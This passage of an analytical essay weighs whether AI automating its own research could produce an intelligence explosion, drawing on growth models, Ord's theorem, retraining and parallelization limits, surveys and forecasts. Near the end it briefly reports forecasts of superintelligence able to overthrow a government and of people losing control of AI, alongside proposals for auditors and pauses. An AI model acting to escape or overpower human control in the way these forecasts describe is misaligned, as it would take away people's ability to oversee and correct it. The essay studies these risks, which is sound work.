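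They inferred σ from how companies divided their spending. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use 10^σ times as much of it per employee. That is about three times as much if σ is 0.5, and a hundred times as much if σ is 2. The data are 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

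Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the model. In the baseline version, the inputs are labour and raw computing power, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The other version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments it allows near the scale of the company's largest models, and the estimate falls to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

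The estimates differ because one version uses the price of a unit of computing power and the other uses the price of an experiment near the scale of the largest models. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. When buyers spend a larger share on something that has become cheaper, they are using it to replace other things. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their scale became more expensive relative to wages. If computing power costs a tenth as much and a leading model needs a hundred times more of it, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. By this second measure, companies were spending a larger share on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

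Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data contain little evidence of how companies respond when that number changes. The baseline has better data but fails a check. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have left the estimate unchanged, but it fell below zero. Headcounts also included staff who did no research, and many of the wages came from job advertisements and similar sources.

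The underlying disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson argue that better software lets experiments run on less compute. If researchers could train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this doesn't help, because the same improvements make the leading models more powerful, and small experiments may reveal little about them. Eth and Davidson concede in a footnote that if the best system were the size of a hypothetical GPT-12, an experiment on a GPT-3-sized system might not be very informative.

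Researchers can sometimes extrapolate from small experiments, though. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-scale test. This raises the number of useful experiments only once, so it does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller experiments were enough.

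Eth and Davidson suggest other ways to save computing power. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and compare its results with every other experiment's. They could also concentrate on prompting, fine-tuning and the software around a model, which need fewer large training runs. These savings are plausible, but a laboratory can eliminate wasted experiments only once. After that, progress would depend on researchers continuing to learn more from the same computing power. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Those figures would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's data.

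### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

The ten-month example assumes that AI can never speed up more than 90% of the work. If AI could eventually speed up 99% of it, the maximum overall speedup would rise from 10 times to 100 times.

Several economists expect these limits to hold back growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that replacing people in research could in principle produce singular growth, but that hard-to-improve sectors keep growth bounded. In later work, Charles Jones, whose growth equation appears above, calls hard-to-improve sectors and tasks "weak links".

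*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a conclusion more favourable to explosive growth. In its model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. Better software might help engineers design better chips, for example, and better chips would make software research more productive. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. This result holds even with bottlenecks, provided AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

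Suppose the slow share of the work halves every year. The limit on research speed then doubles every year, as if the laboratory were doubling a human staff. In Jones's equation, research effort that doubles at regular intervals leads to steady exponential growth. For growth to keep accelerating against such a limit, the halvings have to come faster and faster, so AI progress must itself speed up automation.

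In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. Although the 5% is modest, full automation of software research is a strong assumption because it removes any remaining human bottleneck in the field where the feedback loop is fastest. The result also doesn't apply to a software intelligence explosion on fixed chips, because hardware in the model can improve and the growing economy can pay for more research. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

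### Data

Experiments and training also need data. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. People may also find it hard to write useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics and programming, developers avoid this problem by letting a model attempt many problems, checking its answers automatically and training it on the results. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can test a change and measure whether it helped. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

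A shortage of data might limit what an intelligence explosion produces more than it affects whether one starts. Ord suggests that a very intelligent system could still lack skills that nobody has put into words or that depend on knowledge of a particular setting. Even unlimited computing power might not help in fields where nobody has a clear way to rate the answers.

In a 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill list shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

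### Solomonoff's series

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, forecast that self-improving AI would arrive between 1991 and 2045. In the speed explosion that he imagined, each doubling of computing speed takes AI researchers half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the total time in years is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

The series has infinitely many terms but sums to 4, so computing speed would become infinite after four years.

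No real process could follow the series for long. The tenth doubling would take about 34 hours and the twentieth two minutes, and within each of those periods the researchers would have to design faster chips, manufacture them and move onto them. Even the early terms are optimistic, because each doubling of chip performance has needed more research and more expensive factories than the last.

### Ord's theorem

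Ord generalises the example. He calls the time for one round of the loop the generation time, and writes Tₙ for the generation time of round n and Aₙ for the AI's capability after it. His theorem says that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- Aₙ grows without limit as the rounds continue.

The proof has two cases. If the sum of the generation times is infinite, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite when the period ends. If the sum is finite, infinitely many rounds fit into that time, and by the second condition they take capability past every level.

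Generation times must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough that their sum is finite. If generation n takes 1/n of a year, the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, is infinite, so singular growth is impossible however large the improvements are. If generation n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total is finite, and even a small improvement of 1/n in generation n is enough for singular growth.

Ord uses this comparison to show how sharp the boundary is, but it also shows that singular growth need not be fast. With rounds of 1/n^1.01 years, a capability that starts at 1 is only about 3 after two years and takes about a century to reach infinity. Ord pairs the slower-shrinking rounds with a system that multiplies its capability by 2^A each time, where A is its current capability. This system's growth is not singular, yet after four rounds, or just over two years, its capability is a number with more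 than 600 digits.

### Why a fixed training time does not rule out acceleration

Suppose each round of improvement takes three months, the time needed to train a new model. By Ord's theorem, growth can't then reach infinity in a finite time. It can still be faster than exponential if each new system improves the next by a larger factor.

In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of intelligence. Adding a delay between improvements removes the model's singularity, but growth is still fast. If capability starts at 1 and each three-month round adds its square, the values after each round are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, so capability passes 1,800 within a year. If the improvements took effect continuously, as they do in Bostrom's equation, capability would reach infinity at the end of the first three months, when with fixed rounds it has only doubled.

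In such a process, capability's doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Growth models that use only doubling times don't distinguish the two. In the accelerating case worked out for Jones's equation, every doubling from the twelfth onwards takes less than three months. If a laboratory still needed three months to train each model, every new model would have to be more than twice as efficient as the last to keep that pace.

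Ord thinks it unlikely that generation times can fall close to zero. An agent can complete some rounds in seconds by rewriting the software around a model, but these improvements probably run out while the model stays the same. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new method of making chips can take decades.

If each round multiplies capability by the same factor, a minimum generation time leads to fast exponential growth. Suppose each round doubles capability and the generation time falls from a year to a month, then stays there. Capability goes from doubling once a year to doubling twelve times a year, a 4,096-fold annual increase. Ord thinks something like this is plausible, with growth eventually levelling off as AI approaches its limits. He warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

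### Retraining from scratch

Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. Tom Davidson describes his Forethought paper, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), as a rough research note. His first answer is that retraining would cause only a small delay. He estimates that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six. The laboratory uses five doublings to make its AI more capable and the sixth to train an equally capable model in half the time. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

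The delay from retraining matters more in faster scenarios. If one doubling of efficiency were otherwise enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings.

Davidson's second calculation gives a much longer delay. It begins with an AI that took 100 days to train and has just taken over all research. Half of the computing power then goes to finding better algorithms and half to retraining. The table shows how many months each version of the model takes to reach infinity.

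| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace of progress | Without retraining | With a first run of 100 days | With a first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining roughly triples the time if the first run takes 100 days, and roughly doubles it if the run takes 30 days. The first calculation gives a smaller delay because it assumes laboratories shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. If full automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long, the larger delay is more realistic.

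The months in the table are useful for comparison but are not a forecast. The model assumes continuous retraining with no minimum training time, so it can reach infinity. Ord's theorem rules this out for any laboratory whose training runs cannot become arbitrarily short. The 20% estimate also assumes that the laboratory can keep halving the length of a run.

A laboratory could avoid some of the wait by running an existing model more efficiently, and so running more copies, without training a new one. It could also keep improving the same model through fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools while its researchers look for algorithms to use in the next full run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. These methods could keep progress fast between training runs, but if Ord is right that improvements around an unchanged model run out, they cannot replace full training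 indefinitely.

### Steps that have to wait

More chips can shorten a training run only up to a point. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains that training runs and experiments include calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips.

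Trammell thinks research as a whole has a similar limit. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. In Jones's equation, by contrast, a λ below 1 makes extra researchers less useful, but enough of them can still make progress arbitrarily fast.

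In Trammell's model, the limit depends on "parallelization technology", the tools that let many researchers divide up work and combine the results. An accurate simulator of a factory is one example, since engineers could test many changes on it at once. If such tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual conditions for an explosion still apply. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

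An r above 1 is then necessary for a software intelligence explosion but no longer sufficient. The historical estimates of r come from human research, where Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint, so they are weak evidence of how many AI researchers could usefully work at once. Replacing people with AI could raise that number a lot, because copies can share code and results without years of training, but it would still be finite. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit on useful group size can rise.

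## How each assumption changes the conclusion

If one of these assumptions is false, the full conclusion no longer follows, but a weaker one usually does. For example, slow experiments and long training runs could prevent an intelligence explosion but still leave AI research much faster than it is today. The table shows what follows when each assumption is dropped and the others are kept.

| What turns out to be true | What it rules out | What can still happen |
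|---|---|---|
| No program can do everything a human researcher does | A software intelligence explosion that runs without people | Programs do the tasks they can, and the human share of the work limits the speed-up |
| Copies of an AI add less than the same number of people | Acceleration, but only if r falls below 1 | A large jump in the pace of research, and acceleration if r stays above 1 |
| r is below 1 | Self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips | A burst of progress that slows down, or an explosion that also improves chips |
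| AI can tune existing designs but not find new ones | Progress beyond the limits of those designs without human ideas | Fast gains up to the limit, then a wait for the next idea |
| Every generation takes a fixed minimum time | Singular growth, by Ord's theorem | Exponential growth, or faster if each generation brings a larger improvement |

In the first case, people will always have to do a share of the work, which limits the speed-up just as the slow experiment did in the ten-month project. Someone who doubts that minds are algorithms therefore has to say how large that share is before the doubt can inform forecasts for the next decade.

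The effect of weaker copies on the conclusion depends on how they are weaker. If every copy does a tenth of a person's work, research starts more slowly, but twice as many copies still supply twice as much labour, so r does not change. If each extra copy adds less than the one before, λ falls, and so does r. Ord estimates that putting ten times as many agents on one shared task gives a three- to fivefold gain, which corresponds to a λ between 0.48 and 0.70. With a β of 0.5, r would be between 0.95 and 1.4, so progress might still accelerate.

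Lambert's position in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) is close to the fourth case. He argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast take-off, though he expects a year or more of rapid progress because coding assistants make it easier to solve the engineering problems of training larger models. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested would fit this case too, since they did all the engineering but never replaced a failing idea with a better one.

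An r below 1 rules out only an explosion driven by software alone. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds one feedback loop in which AI also improves chip technology, and another in which it also expands chip production. Forethought considers the first more likely than not to accelerate, and the second very likely to do so eventually. Both would take longer to start than a software explosion because they need new chips.

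### A failed explosion, worked through

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1, as in the slowing case above, so r is 0.7. Before automation, efficiency doubles once a year. AI then takes over all the research, and the pace jumps tenfold, so the first doubling takes 1.2 months. Each later doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Months for this doubling | Total months | Efficiency (start = 1) |
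|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 4th | 2.2 | 6.7 | 16 |
| 6th | 3.4 | 12.9 | 64 |
| 8th | 5.1 | 22.2 | 256 |
| 10th | 7.8 | 36.3 | 1,024 |
| 11th | 9.6 | 45.9 | 2,048 |
| 12th | 11.8 | 57.8 | 4,096 |

Progress slows at every step, and by the twelfth doubling the pace is back to about one doubling a year. By then, efficiency has risen about 2,000-fold in a little under four years. At the old pace, it would have risen 14-fold in that time, and a 2,000-fold gain would have taken eleven years.

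With λ = 0.7, a tenfold jump requires about 27 times as much research labour, since 27^0.7 is about 10. Going from thousands of human researchers to the millions of researcher-equivalents that Chan and colleagues estimate would increase research labour a thousandfold, which would produce a 126-fold jump if λ were the only limit. A shortage of chips for experiments could keep the jump far below either figure.

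The size of the burst depends heavily on the jump and on the gap between β and λ. The number of doublings before the pace returns to its old level is

log₂(jump) ÷ (β − λ)

which is 3.32 ÷ 0.3, or about 11, in this example. If the jump were only threefold, efficiency would rise about 39-fold in about three years, compared with roughly eightfold at the old pace. If the jump were tenfold but the gap were 0.6, efficiency would rise about 46-fold in two years.

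The example also assumes that automation happens all at once. If AI takes over the work gradually, it will use up some of the easy improvements before the last task is automated, and no single year's progress will look as dramatic. A 2,000-fold gain in efficiency lets a laboratory run 2,000 times as many copies of an AI system on the same chips, or train a model that would previously have needed far more chips, but it does not make the system 2,000 times as intelligent.

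### The weak and strong singularity hypotheses

Philosophers often call the claim that AI will improve itself explosively the singularity hypothesis. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) split it into a weak and a strong version. Roughly, the strong version requires the ambitious growth assumptions that Thorstad criticizes, while the weak version requires only a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is better supported and faces weaker objections, yet is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using a mathematical model and measurements of progress in machine learning.

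The worked example fits the weak version but not the strong one. Ord argues that the weak version is still worrying, because a feedback loop that only multiplies the speed of progress, or soon dies out, would probably speed up the processes that create risks more than those that reduce them. AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research and a company's deliberations about what to do with them. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that a rapid change large enough to matter for safety is credible.

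"Nearly as worrying" may be too strong, though. If β were 0.5 instead of 1, growth in the example would accelerate, and efficiency would reach a thousand times its starting level in 7 months instead of 36. A government can pass a law and rival companies can catch up in three years, but probably not in seven months. The difference is much smaller early on, since efficiency rises 16-fold in about four months if β is 0.5 and seven if β is 1.

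### Who bears the burden of proof

Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim, meaning that it has a low probability before anyone considers the evidence for it, and so requires extraordinary evidence. In his view, it isn't enough to show that long periods of very fast growth are physically possible, or that a few considerations suggest them.

Bayes's rule shows how much evidence this demands:

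new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim with a prior probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so evidence with a ratio of 10 raises its probability to only about 9%. Reaching 50% would take a ratio of 99, compared with only 4 for a claim that starts at 20%.

The disagreement is therefore largely about the prior, which depends on the exact claim. Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is right to give that a low prior, since very few things have ever grown this way, and some that seemed to, such as the world's population, stopped doing so. The weak hypothesis deserves a higher prior because, although it requires a large increase in research labour, it can be true even if returns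 are too low for acceleration.

People who expect little change even if AI takes over all the research at a leading laboratory must also explain why the extra labour would be almost useless. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. That is plausible, but it does not show that ten times as many would speed it up by as much. In the earlier example with an elasticity σ of 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth makes research nine times slower, while multiplying it by ten makes research only 5.3 times faster.

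The burden of proof also depends on whether the evidence is meant to justify belief or preparation. Chan and colleagues conclude that a "coherent pathway" to an explosion is consistent with the existing evidence. Thorstad would consider that far too little to justify believing in one. But Chan and colleagues use it to argue that the possibility deserves serious attention, and a modest probability can be enough for that when the stakes are high. Thorstad can still ask them to defend the probability, because money and attention spent on an unlikely danger can't go to other problems.

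### Multiplying the assumptions

Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow self-improvement, so a fast and sustained process has to overcome all the major ones. A reader might extend this reasoning by multiplying the probabilities of the assumptions, though Thorstad does not. If an explosion depends on five assumptions, each with a probability of 60%, the product is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

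That figure is correct only if the assumptions are independent. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that AI turns out to be good at research in general. If it does, each assumption holds with a probability of 90%, and if it doesn't, with a probability of 30%. Each one still has an overall probability of 60%, but the probability that all five hold is

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵ ≈ 30%

which is almost four times as high.

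Some of the real assumptions are probably linked in this way. AI researchers who could reliably predict the results of large experiments from small ones would need less computing power and waste fewer long training runs. Links can also make an explosion less likely. For example, a laboratory with millions of excellent AI researchers would run short of chips for experiments sooner than one with a few hundred.

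Someone listing obstacles to an intelligence explosion can also count one difficulty twice. One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that ideas are getting harder to find, and another is that intelligence has grown slowly relative to computing power. He considers the objection that the first might explain the second, and replies that this would only relocate the problem. That is fair, but if the two are the same problem, it should lower the probability of an explosion only once.

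Multiplying the probabilities of two conditions sometimes gives a good estimate of the probability that both hold. In Tadepalli's simulation, the efficiency condition held in 56% of the draws and the capability condition in 86%. Multiplying these gives 48%, close to the 49% of draws in which both held. But this match reflects how the simulation drew its inputs, and the two conditions may be more closely linked in real research.

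### How opinion divides

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of these thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones.

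Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Interviewees gave several explanations. One with experience at a leading company said that people there had seen sceptical arguments repeatedly turn out to be false. Others pointed out that people who expect automated research are more likely to join such companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". All of these explanations could be true, so where researchers work is a poor guide to who is right.

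The numbers are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. The interviews also took place before the laboratories published most of their figures on automation.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is suspicious of the companies' motives. He describes the intelligence explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom, and notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on its acceleration and was about to list its shares, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. These facts are a good reason to want the redacted evidence published, but they don't show that the estimate is wrong.

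In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November 2026 discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, two forecasters disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the probability at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it above 50%. Erdil says they differ mainly on how likely an explosion is without more chips or data. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give that a high probability, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and he expects a large acceleration to follow.

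The two agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge. By Bayes's rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move Erdil from 20% to 50%. They also agreed that the world needs a realistic plan in either case.

Other forecasts from the same month are just as far apart. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, says there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). On the sceptical side, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Like Thorstad's fishing argument, this implies that β is positive,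 but not that it is larger than λ.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Garicano and Imas's work and arguments from both sides. He says that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether an explosion is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it, and he increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have. The 2,000-fold example partly supports him, because an r of 1 is not the boundary between harmless and dangerous progress. But the question of an explosion is still worth asking, because the difference between 7 months and 36 matters a great deal to anyone who has to respond.

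### What each view recommends

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion, because progress during one would be faster than normal policymaking. They propose that companies report standard measures, such as the share of research contributions that comes from AI and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Independent auditors could examine AI systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants.

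Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could control the pace by making further development conditional on adequate safety measures, limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or working with data centres on ways to pause particular research projects. They admit that such powers are open to abuse, since a government could use badly written rules to hold back every company except a favoured one.

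Most of these preparations would be useful even if the explosion failed. In the worked example, eight of the first eleven doublings happen within 22 months, while legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more broadly for preparation, on the grounds that a century of technological progress in a few years would force many decisions that are hard to reverse.

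Thorstad draws nearly the opposite lesson from his doubts. He notes that belief in the singularity hypothesis helped to move charitable money from global health and development towards preventing an AI catastrophe, and lower confidence in the hypothesis weakens the case for that shift. He still thinks it important, though less urgent, to have "windfall clauses" that would oblige AI companies to share profits above a certain level. He welcomes arguments for catastrophic risk that do not assume a singularity, but says that their proponents have more to prove. They must show how AI that improves more slowly could overtake all its rivals, and how it could destroy humanity without overwhelming intelligence. They must also explain why people should act now, when later generations may have more money and know more about the technology.

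His point about rivals is strong, because slower progress gives competitors and governments more time. The argument for waiting is weaker, because it applies to distant threats, and a low r doesn't make a threat distant. If laboratories automate their research within a few years, the burst in the worked example would come soon afterwards, too soon for later generations to help respond.

The case for slowing AI development depends more on the probabilities. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the American companies could then no longer risk slowing down, even if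 their own models were going wrong.

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One objection was that a precise limit is easy to check but becomes a poor measure of the danger it is meant to detect. A rule tied to self-sustaining acceleration would have this problem, since the 2,000-fold burst would never trigger it. Almost all the interviewees favoured making the companies' work more transparent. Sceptics also have reason to want this information, because figures on research labour and efficiency would show whether returns are diminishing as fast as Thorstad expects.
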